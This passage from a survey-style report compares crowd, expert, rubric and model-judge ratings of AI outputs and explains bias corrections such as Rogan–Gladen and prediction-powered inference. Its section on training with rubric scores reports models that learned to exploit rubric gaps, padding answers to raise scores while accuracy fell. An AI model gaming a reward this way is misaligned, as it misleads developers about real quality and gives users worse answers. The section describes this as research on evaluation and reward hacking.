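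Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training. Workers given extra instructions were still paid $1.25, those given three practice examples with explanations were paid $1.75, and those given three side-by-side comparisons were paid $2.25. The practice examples worked best but raised accuracy only to about 55%. No method significantly improved accuracy on stories, news or recipes taken separately.

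*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared MTurk workers with more skilled readers. Three workers rated each of 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, on scales from 1 to 5. All the workers came from English-speaking countries and had good records on the site. Three English teachers then rated the same stories. New workers rated the human stories on three different days, so the first row of the table gives a range for those stories.

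| Raters | Coherence: human | Coherence: GPT-2 | Relevance to the prompt: human | Relevance to the prompt: GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, one story at a time | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd, both stories together | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The teachers saw a clear difference between the human and GPT-2 stories, while the MTurk workers saw little or none when they rated the stories one at a time. Rating 200 stories three times each cost $144 with MTurk workers and $187.50 with the teachers, so the better ratings cost 30% more. Three certified teachers found on Upwork reached similar conclusions for $262.50.

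The same three teachers rated both sets of stories, which gave them an advantage besides their training. Each crowd worker saw only one set and had nothing to compare it with. When the researchers showed new crowd workers a human story and a GPT-2 story together, the workers rated the GPT-2 story clearly lower. These workers earned $0.35 for two stories instead of $0.20 for one, so each story cost less to rate. A developer should therefore try a better task design before paying for better raters, although the teachers still saw a larger difference between the human and GPT-2 stories.

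The choice also depends on what the raters are judging. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of research on evaluating generated text, cites a finding that crowd workers struggle to judge whether a summary is useful or repeats itself, but that their ratings of its other qualities are usable if researchers interpret them carefully.

### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests can check computer code for almost nothing, but they can pass code that a skilled human rater would reject. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released that year, 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the automated tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use.

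All four submissions that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, and three of the four had poor documentation. METR's staff estimated that fixing each one would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original programmers needed for a typical task. These estimates are rough. The staff did not maintain the projects, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

In METR's larger and better follow-up study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four programmers who maintain three open-source projects reviewed 296 submissions from five AI models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark that relies on automated tests. Reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code. To measure how strict they were, METR also gave them 47 human submissions that the projects had already accepted, and they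 approved only 68% of these.

After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the models' scores were about 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The maintainers also looked at failed submissions for 27 of the tasks and found a valid solution to only one. The tests therefore erred mostly by passing code that a maintainer would reject.

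The tests also missed differences between models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed on almost the same number of tasks, 61 and 60, but METR found GPT-5's code substantially lower in quality than the Anthropic models'. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models. The models also could not revise their work after a review, as human programmers normally can.

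### Pay, time and working conditions

Skilled raters are of little use if the terms of the job encourage them to rush. Karpinska and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.20 per story, which they expected to come to at least $14 an hour because they assumed each story would take 50 to 55 seconds. But the teachers took an average of 70 seconds for a human-written story and 87 for one by GPT-2. A crowd worker who took that long would have earned only $8 to $10 an hour, while one who spent 13 seconds per story would have earned $55.

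About 42% of the crowd's ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds per story. Amazon's records overstated the time spent because some workers accepted many tasks at once and the clock ran on all of them. One worker averaged 360 seconds per story in those records, but the median gap between that worker's submissions was 13 seconds.

Paying by the hour removes the reward for rushing. Stiennon and colleagues did this, although raters still had to meet a minimum speed to keep the job. METR paid its maintainers by the hour and added a bonus if other reviewers judged their work high quality. The teachers in the story experiment received a fixed fee, so they too could have earned more per hour by hurrying, but they took their time. Professional habits or a personal connection to the researchers may therefore matter as much as the form of payment.

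Unclear criteria also waste a skilled rater's time. Ziegler and colleagues found that even honest raters, themselves included, struggled to be consistent when summaries had different faults. One might be inaccurate and another incomplete, and the instructions did not specify which was worse. They suggested asking raters to describe or correct problems instead, since two people who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both are real. The professional translators did much the same when they marked errors. The English teachers, who had no detailed scoring guide, needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard and said that a guide would have helped. Once experts have written such a guide, a developer can also give it to a model judge.

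The teachers earned about $20 an hour, not much more than the $14 intended for crowd workers, but raters with other skills cost far more. In 2022, an AI alignment researcher said their team had ruled out human ratings of code quality because software engineers were too expensive. Most raters are contractors, who usually get few benefits and little job security, so a higher hourly rate is the main way to attract better ones. Developers find it hard to offer permanent jobs because each project may need different people.

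### A company that nobody founded

By 2022, some people in AI safety thought the field needed a supplier of human data that put quality ahead of cost. A charitable fund listed the idea among projects it wanted to support. Supporters argued that if future AI systems learn human values from ratings, better ratings will help them learn those values more accurately. A supplier that understood alignment research could also make many small decisions without consulting its customers, and apply what it learned about hiring, instructions and software to later projects.

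Another argument was that some research is impossible unless raters meet a minimum standard of care. An experiment might require them to use a tool that searches for inputs on which a model fails, or to study a display of the model's internal workings. Such experiments fail if raters don't reliably follow the instructions, and adding more raters doesn't fix this.

Two recent graduates spent about half a summer investigating whether to start such a company and interviewed about 15 alignment researchers. Many said they lacked high-quality data more than data in general. One said their team would pay about three times its current rate for much better ratings. That team had recently spent a month preparing test items, screening raters and adjusting instructions.

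The graduates nevertheless decided against it. No research team said human data was a bottleneck it would go to great lengths to fix. Surge AI's customers were mostly satisfied, and several large developers were building their own teams. The graduates guessed that even if the company did unusually well, it would have about ten good staff after five years.

The graduates also concluded that much of the difficulty lay in the work itself. Researchers often find out what they want only after seeing what raters produce, so they revise the task repeatedly and can't simply hand it to a supplier. One person at OpenAI said that further improvements in quality had required the team's own time, not just money. The graduates still believed that skilled human ratings were important and suggested that people who wanted to improve them join an existing company such as Surge AI.

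## The case for language models as raters

Instead of recruiting better people, a developer can use a model judge, which is much cheaper and doesn't tire. The model only has to rate about as well as the people the developer would otherwise hire, not better than the best experts, since its low price makes up for a small loss in quality.

In an early example, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human ratings of harmlessness with those of a model, which compared answers against a fixed list of written principles. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported that a strong model judge agreed with people on about 85% of the comparisons in MT-Bench, before any adjustment for chance. The same year, Harrison Lee and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of human and model ratings. Model ratings cost much less, however, so a developer with a fixed budget can buy far more of them.

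### What the same money buys

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic preference pairs at equal cost. They trained three small open models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) to answer users helpfully and to summarize Reddit posts, spending $100, $200, $300, $400 or $1,000 on one type of pair or the other. The human pairs came from existing datasets, and they priced these at $1.30 each. Because $100 buys only 76 human pairs but about 9,800 synthetic pairs for helpfulness, they also tried $13,000 worth of human pairs.

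A model with 8 billion parameters generated each synthetic pair by playing a user with a randomly chosen background, writing a short conversation or post, and then writing two answers or summaries. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compared each pair 32 times in shuffled order, and the answer or summary it chose most often was labelled as preferred. These repeated comparisons made up about 99% of the cost.

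Each model learned to imitate the preferred answers and then trained on the pairs. A third model, gpt-oss-20b, then compared each model's answers to 2,048 new prompts with reference answers from the human datasets.

Synthetic pairs matched or beat human pairs at every budget where both were tried. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars. Further spending added little and sometimes made results worse. When the budget rose to $1,000, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79%, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

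Human pairs needed a much larger budget. With $13,000 worth of human pairs, Llama and Qwen overtook their best synthetic results on helpfulness, but Olmo did not. On summarization, human pairs never matched synthetic pairs, even though they came from the closely supervised raters OpenAI hired in 2020. Llama reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 worth of human pairs, and 72% with synthetic pairs that cost at most $1,000. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 human pairs, and took about 6,000 pairs, or $7,800, to recover.

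Mixing human and synthetic pairs didn't help. Banerjee and colleagues spent between 95% and 99% of a $13,000 budget on human pairs and the rest on synthetic ones. A human pair for helpfulness costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one, so even a 95% share left nearly seven synthetic pairs for every human pair. In nearly every case, the mixture did worse on average than the better of the two sources alone. Llama's win rate on summarization, for instance, stayed between 52% and 56%. The researchers did not test whether a few human ratings, chosen for the cases where they would help most, could improve on synthetic pairs more cheaply.

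Training on one of the human helpfulness datasets left every model with a lower win rate than it started with. That dataset infers preferences from Reddit scores, which also rise with humor and visibility.

### Limits of the comparison

The two kinds of pair had different prompts and answers as well as different raters. The human summarization pairs date from 2020, while a much newer model wrote the synthetic summaries, so some of the advantage may come from having better summaries to imitate. The experiment shows which dataset was the better purchase, but it doesn't show that Qwen-3-32B judges summaries better than OpenAI's raters did.

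The win rates also came from a model judge, which two of the paper's authors checked on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, it agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other 60% of the time. With 50 comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of 11 to 14 points. Agreement also can't show whether the judge favoured models trained on another model's ratings. Model judges can favour an answer for its position, its length or its resemblance to their own writing, and shuffling the answers removes only the position bias.

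The judge's instructions for summaries, which put format and brevity ahead of coverage, may also have mattered. Models trained on synthetic pairs wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 213 for models trained on human pairs.

The price of $1.30 comes from a 2022 project that paid crowd workers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples. The pattern held at any price between $1.00 and $1.60, but real prices vary much more than that. The 10,000 human pairs that beat the best synthetic results for two of the models would cost $13,000 at $1.30 each. They would cost $1,000 at $0.10, the low end of the estimate for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and $100,000 at an expert's price of, say, $10.

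All the models in the experiment were small by current standards. A stronger model might write or judge synthetic pairs well enough to raise the level at which the pairs stop helping.

### A test for replacing human raters

A more direct way to compare raters is to have a model and several people rate the same items. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, give a rule for deciding from such a comparison whether the model may take over. It requires at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items:

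1. Set one person's ratings aside.
2. For each item, calculate what share of the other people gave the same rating as the model, and what share gave the same rating as the person set aside.
3. Let ρ_model be the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as the person does. Let ρ_person be the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count towards both.
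4. Test whether ρ_model is significantly greater than ρ_person − ε. The allowance ε reflects the higher cost of a human rating. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
5. Repeat this for each person, with a stricter significance threshold to allow for running several tests.
6. Accept the model if it wins against at least half of the people.

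Suppose a model and a rater called Carla rate 100 items. The model matches the other people better than Carla does on 12 items, worse on 18 and equally well on 70, so ρ_model is 0.82 and ρ_person is 0.88. The gap of 0.06 has a standard error of about 0.055. If Carla is an expert, the allowance is 0.2 and the gap is 0.14 below it, which is more than 2.5 standard errors, so the model wins. If she is a crowd worker, the allowance is 0.1 and the gap is only 0.04 below it, which could easily be chance, so the model does not win.

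The allowance ε is larger for annotators who cost more, so the same ratings can justify replacing an expert but not a crowd worker. A developer who wants expert accuracy, and not just good value for money, should choose a smaller ε.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models that are now outdated. With plain instructions, no model passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of expert ratings of summaries. When four worked examples were added to the instructions, two models passed on SummEval. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed when rating colour but struggled with shape, so a developer can't assume that a model that passes on one question will pass on another about the same material.

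The test also requires the same people to rate all the items. That is often impractical for preference pairs, where a large pool of people may give only a few ratings each. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by drawing three human ratings for each item and replacing one at random with the model's. It then measures how much this changes the three raters' chance-adjusted agreement, and repeats the calculation on many random samples of the items. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by less than 10%, with 95% confidence. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement must stay above 0.56 after the replacement.

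They tested 18 models on 20 datasets covering text, images, audio and video. When told to reason step by step, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, or 35%. With the best instructions for each pairing, this rose to 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets. One dataset came with an answer key, so the researchers could check the test itself. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

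A pass means little when people barely agree, because adding a model can hardly make their agreement worse. In simulations, even a model that rated at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, but most of their datasets of preferences between model outputs fell below that. This restriction is serious because developers train reward models on these kinds of preferences. Both tests also treat the group as the standard, so a model that shares the group's bias can pass.

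A developer can also have models do only part of the labelling. In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) had one model label items and another estimate which labels were probably wrong, so that people reviewed only the most suspicious ones. On most of their datasets, models trained on the resulting labels performed within 2% of models trained entirely on human labels, while human labelling costs fell by up to 90%. The tasks were mostly classification with fairly clear answers, such as naming the object in a picture.

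### Criteria that experts write once

A judge that only picks the better answer must decide what "better" means. Experts can define this in advance by writing a rubric for each prompt, which lists the criteria for an answer and the points each is worth. A model judge then decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The developer pays for the experts' time once per prompt, however many answers the judge rates.

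The best-known example is OpenAI's HealthBench. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it and that it covers 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion in its rubrics is worth between −10 and +10 points. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 10 points for advising the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and −8 for recommending an unsuitable drug. An answer that advises calling an ambulance but recommends the drug would earn 2 of the 15 available points, or 13%.

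To test how well a model applies such criteria, HealthBench collected 60,896 verdicts from physicians, each on whether an answer met a particular one of 34 general criteria. It scored the model's agreement with the physicians using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts. Random guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1. HealthBench reported 0.709 for GPT-4.1, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check and got 0.707.

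Physicians don't agree with one another much better than that. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project to build open medical models, scored an open model, Gemma-4-31B, at 0.698 on the same verdicts, while individual physicians scored 0.672 when compared with their colleagues. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, found the opposite on 52 of the cases, where model judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 and physicians scored 0.728. The *MeditronFO* result covers the full set and deserves more weight. It suggests that a good model applies these criteria about as reliably as one physician does.

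This is a modest standard, though. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), 94% of the cases had verdicts from exactly two physicians, so most disagreements were ties that no majority could settle. A developer should also compare models only on scores from the same judge, because Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for one question and stricter on the general ones.

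A language model can apply a rubric at very little cost. In a small training run for *Autorubric* (2026), a model judge rated answers to several hundred prompts, with about seven expert-curated criteria each, for about $12 in total. Having a model write the criteria also saves the experts' fees, but it makes the ratings less accurate. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) cites a finding that a judge was about 27 points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones.

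### Errors that no criterion mentions

Even physicians can't foresee every way an answer might go wrong. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 answer 500 HealthBench questions. Another model then copied the answers and inserted one clinical error into each copy, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. A judge scored each original and its copy with the same rubric. Twelve clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they concluded the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

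Most often, the two answers received the same score. In one example, multiplying a dose by a hundred did not change the score. With ties counted as half, the original beat the altered copy in about 60% of pairs on HealthBench, which has about 11 criteria per question. A rubric that could not distinguish the two would give 50%, and the result was close to that on HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question.

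Ties were still the most common result when Farrow and colleagues repeated the scoring with different judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2. A rubric reliably catches an error only if one of its criteria mentions the altered fact. Physicians can anticipate that an answer might fail to recommend urgent care, but they can't list every wrong number it might contain. Rubrics were especially poor at catching wrong doses and treatment thresholds, although the clinicians agreed that such errors matter.

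Looking up each claim on the web can catch some of these errors. On 380 pairs with tied scores, an automated fact-checker caught the inserted error about 78% of the time. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified the original answers.

### Training on rubric scores

Gaps in a rubric matter more when a developer trains a model on the rubric's scores, because the model can learn to exploit them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using rubrics that other models had written. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for one version and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model, for another. When compared with medical experts' verdicts on a separate set of answers, GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1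 score of 0.76 and GPT-OSS-120B had a score of 0.80.

That small difference had large effects. As training went on, the researchers measured what share of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met were marked as unmet by all three of a group of leading models. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or merely touched on the right topic.

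Even with the stronger judge, the model still exploited gaps in the rubrics. The three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of medical prompts when they applied the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% when they judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual accuracy, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for concision.

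Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics rewarded additions too heavily. About 90% of the points were for including something, and only 9% were for being correct or leaving something out. The trained model's medical answers became almost three times as long. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are less lopsided, at 76% and 23%. But the trained model's score on HealthBench also rose, so a developer relying on that score would have seen only an improvement.

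This evidence is limited because models also gave the verdicts without rubrics, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar decline on physicians' criteria that the researchers had kept out of training. A model's score for the appropriateness of its answers fell from 54.1 to 26.0 after rubric-based training. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for that case.

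Answers can also get shorter during training. In the *Autorubric* training run, which used expert-curated criteria, they became a third shorter while rubric scores rose, although the scores slipped again towards the end. The shortening may be due to the task, which was to follow detailed instructions, rather than to who wrote the criteria.

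## The case for correcting cheap ratings with a small trusted sample

A model judge that passes too many answers is still useful if the developer knows how large the excess is. Supporters of this view therefore measure the bias on a trusted sample and remove it, rather than look for an unbiased judge or crowd. They don't need to know why the judge errs.

The correction applies to averages, such as a pass rate or a win rate. It doesn't identify which individual ratings are wrong, so it is mainly useful for testing models, not training them.

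Suppose a model judge rates 5,000 of a model's answers and passes 70% of them. The developer picks another 200 answers at random from the same source, and both the judge and a group of experts rate them.

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 118 | 22 | 140 |
| Judge fails | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 124 | 76 | 200 |

On these 200 answers, the judge passes 70% and the experts pass 62%.

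### Working back from the judge's error rates

Epidemiologists have long dealt with the same problem. A medical test misses some sick people and wrongly flags some healthy ones, so the share of people who test positive differs from the share who are ill. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) derive in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Applied to ratings, let θ be the true share of good answers and p the share that the judge passes. The judge passes some good answers and some bad ones:

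p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee and colleagues use this formula to correct scores from model judges. Their example judge gave a score of 60% to a model that was right half the time, and the formula recovers the true figure: (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50.

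In the 200-answer sample, the judge's sensitivity is 118/124, or 95.2%, and its specificity is 54/76, or 71.1%. The corrected pass rate is (0.700 + 0.711 − 1) / (0.952 + 0.711 − 1), or 62%.

The denominator measures how much more often the judge passes a good answer than a bad one. If it is zero, the judge's ratings contain no information and the formula can't be used because it divides by zero. If it is small, the division magnifies every error in the other figures, and the estimate can fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

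The error rates can also be very uncertain. Edwards and colleagues correct a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the estimate of specificity came from only 32 people without HIV. A developer faces the same problem with a very good model. If 95% of its answers are right, a trusted sample of 200 will contain only about ten bad answers from which to estimate specificity.

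### Subtracting the judge's average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a more direct route. Instead of estimating two error rates, they estimate the judge's average error on the trusted sample and subtract it from the judge's average on the large set:

estimate = judge's average on the large set − (judge's average − experts' average, both on the trusted sample)

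In the example, this is 0.70 − (0.70 − 0.62) = 0.62, the same answer as before.

This removes the bias because, on average, the first term equals the judge's true pass rate, p, and the term in brackets equals p − θ. Subtracting the second from the first leaves θ, however bad the judge is. The proof depends on the trusted sample being drawn at random from the same source as the large set, and on nobody having used it to adjust the judge. The experts' ratings also count as the truth here, so any bias the experts share remains.

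Survey statisticians already used this formula for averages and called it the "difference estimator". Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the approach to medians and other statistics and tried it on data from fields such as astronomy and ecology.

Both corrected estimates match the experts' own average of 62% only because the judge passed 70% of both sets. If it had passed 74% of the 5,000 answers, prediction-powered inference would give 66% and Rogan–Gladen 68%. The judge's higher pass rate on the large set would suggest that the trusted sample happened to contain too few good answers.

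The extra information can make the estimate more precise. With n expert ratings and N answers that only the judge rates, the variance of the estimate is:

variance of (judge − expert)/n + variance of judge/N

When N is large, the first term matters most. In the example, the difference between the judge's and the experts' ratings has a variance of 0.134, compared with 0.236 for the experts' ratings alone. The developer can therefore estimate the judge's average error more precisely than the pass rate.

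A poor judge has the opposite effect. If the judge passed half of all answers at random, the difference would have a variance of 0.486, about twice that of the experts' ratings, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

### Choosing how much weight to give the judge

A refinement called PPI++ guards against poor judges by adding a weight, λ:

estimate = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the trusted sample)

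A weight of 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a suitable λ never makes it less precise than the expert ratings alone. The best value is:

λ = covariance of judge and expert ratings / (variance of judge ratings × (1 + n/N))

In the example, this is 0.156 / (0.21 × 1.04), or 0.71. The developer must estimate λ from the trusted sample, so the guarantee is only approximate when the sample is small.

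| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 70% | 0.6 | 68.7–71.3% |
| Experts alone | 62% | 3.4 | 55.3–68.7% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 62% | 3.6 | 54.9–69.1% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 62% | 2.7 | 56.8–67.2% |
| PPI++ | 62% | 2.5 | 57.1–66.9% |

The judge's ratings alone give the narrowest interval, but the estimate is probably wrong. Rogan–Gladen is slightly less precise than the expert ratings alone, so adding the judge's ratings this way doesn't help here. PPI++ is as precise as about 380 expert ratings would be, so the judge's ratings add as much precision as about 180 more expert ratings. At $10 per expert rating and one cent per judge rating, $52 of judge ratings replaces about $1,800 of expert ratings.

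Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the order of the three corrections holds generally for yes/no ratings. In large samples, prediction-powered inference has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and no standard method has lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight. In their simulations, when the judge was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

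They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. The votes covered three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 comparisons each. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, and a random 10% of the votes served as the trusted sample. Over 1,000 random splits, the uncorrected judge's 90% interval never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair. The PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide on average, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen.

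However, an interval of 27 points is too wide for most decisions. The 41 to 49 human votes in each trusted sample would alone have given a narrower interval, about 23 to 26 points by the usual formula. The correction removed the judges' bias, but these judges were too weak to narrow the interval.

### What a judge's ratings are worth

The value of a judge depends on the squared correlation, ρ², between its ratings and the experts'. This is the share of the variation in the experts' ratings that the judge's ratings can account for. For the 200 answers:

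ρ = (118 × 54 − 22 × 6) / √(124 × 76 × 140 × 60) = 0.70

Squaring this correlation gives about 0.49. With unlimited judge ratings, PPI++ makes each expert rating as informative as 1/(1 − ρ²) expert ratings used alone, which is just under two. The 5,000 judge ratings already make the 200 expert ratings as informative as 380, and five million would raise that only to 394.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) turns this into a rule of thumb that using the judge reduces the number of expert ratings a developer needs by a fraction of about ρ². In the example, about 104 expert ratings with the judge are as good as 200 without it.

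Agreement is a poor guide to this value. The judge and the experts agree on 86% of the answers, which might suggest more than a twofold saving. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge passes 90% of its answers at random. This judge agrees with the experts 82% of the time and has no bias, but its ratings are worthless because they don't depend on the answers. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a worthless judge of this kind can have any level of agreement from 50% to just under 100%.

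Early savings were small. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) reduced costs by only 7% to 13% by combining MTurk workers' ratings with automatic scores, such as one based on the wording an answer shares with a reference answer. The wording score tracked the average quality of different question-answering systems well, but its correlation with people's ratings of individual answers from one system was only 0.31. A correlation of about 0.71 is needed to halve the number of human ratings.

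Chaganty and colleagues also showed that disagreement among raters limits the savings from automatic scores, so better human ratings make automatic scores more valuable. If γ is the variance among people rating the same item divided by the variance in quality between items, then even with a perfect automatic score, one human rating can replace at most (1 + γ)/γ ratings used alone. For the overall quality of summaries, γ was 1.00, so the limit was two. When workers edited the summaries instead of scoring them, γ fell to 0.36 and the limit rose to 3.8, but each rating cost about $0.40 instead of $0.15.

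Model judges usually do somewhat better than the automatic scores of 2018. In the later studies that Dorner and colleagues reviewed, corrected model judges rarely added more than 50% to the value of the expert ratings and never doubled it.

### Accurate judges that reverse a ranking

Correction can matter even to a developer who only wants to know which model is best. A bias that affects every model equally leaves their order unchanged, but Dorner and colleagues show that a judge's bias can depend on the quality of the model, and that even an accurate judge can put models in exactly the wrong order.

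Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions and the judge's answers serve as the answer key. The judge is right on 80 questions. Model A is right on the same 80 and 5 more, so its true score is 85. Model B is right on the same 80 and 15 more, so its true score is 95.

The judge marks an answer correct when it matches the judge's own answer. Model A agrees with the judge on 80 questions that both get right and 15 that both get wrong, so it scores 95. Model B agrees with the judge on the same 80 but on only 5 that both get wrong, so it scores 85. Model B is the better model but scores lower, because a model loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong.

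Real models don't improve this neatly, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which that model is right 79% of the time. This greatly changed the ranking of the ten leading models of mid-2024, though it did not fully reverse it. An artificial judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random barely changed the ranking. For ranking models, whether a judge's errors depend on which model it is rating matters more than how many errors it makes.

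A judge that usually agrees with experts can still rank models incorrectly. A judge with 86% agreement can overrate one model by as much as 14 points and underrate another by as much as 14, so in the worst case it guarantees the correct ranking only when the true gap is more than 28 points. Leading models often differ by only a few points. Guaranteeing the correct ranking of two models 2 points apart from agreement alone would require a judge that agrees with experts more than 99% of the time. Correcting each model's score with its own trusted sample avoids this problem, provided the samples are large enough.

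### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues' main result is a limit on the saving. They prove that no unbiased method that uses only yes/no ratings from the judge and the experts can make one expert rating worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) expert ratings. They also show that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it is rating, so such a judge can at most double the value of the expert ratings.

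A model that makes few mistakes is hard to judge. Suppose it gives 90 good answers and 10 bad ones, and the judge rates 90 of the 100 correctly, so it makes as many mistakes as the model. The judge's ratings are most informative if it marks all 10 bad answers as bad, along with 10 good ones. Even then, only half the answers it marks as bad are bad. The squared correlation between its ratings and the correct ones is 0.44, so each expert rating combined with the judge's ratings is worth at most about 1.8 expert ratings used alone.

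The full proof checks every other arrangement. It fixes the agreement, a, and the model's true pass rate, and finds the specificity that gives the highest ρ². This is always at one of the extremes. If the specificity is 0, ρ² is at most 1/9. If the specificity is 1 and a is below two-thirds, ρ² stays below 1/4. If the specificity is 1 and a is higher, ρ² is greatest when the pass rate equals a:

ρ² = (2a − 1)/(2a)

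This approaches one half as a approaches 100%, but never reaches it.

The theorem does not apply to the 200-answer example because the judge, which misjudges 14% of the answers, is much more accurate than the model, which fails 38%. The limit of about two in that example comes only from the correlation that the developer measured. For a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model, the theorem's general form gives a limit of four, though the actual saving may be far lower.

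In Dorner and colleagues' tests on MMLU, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, which was much weaker. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, the saving came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. Replacing the judge's yes/no verdicts with the probability it gave to the model's answer increased the savings, but they remained below a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged a stronger model.

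These models are old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it rates. A developer testing a new flagship model will often have no better model to use as a judge. The limit also applies to crowd workers whose majority vote is less accurate than the model.

A developer can avoid the limit when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A rubric or a reference solution might make checking easy enough, but the developer would still have to measure the correlation. Older or smaller models also remain cheap to test, because a leading model can judge them.

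### One trusted sample for several models

Rogan–Gladen is less precise than prediction-powered inference, but it seems to let a developer reuse one trusted sample across models. Sensitivity and specificity describe the judge, so a developer might measure them on one model's answers and use them to correct the scores of ten others. Lee and colleagues showed that this works if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct.

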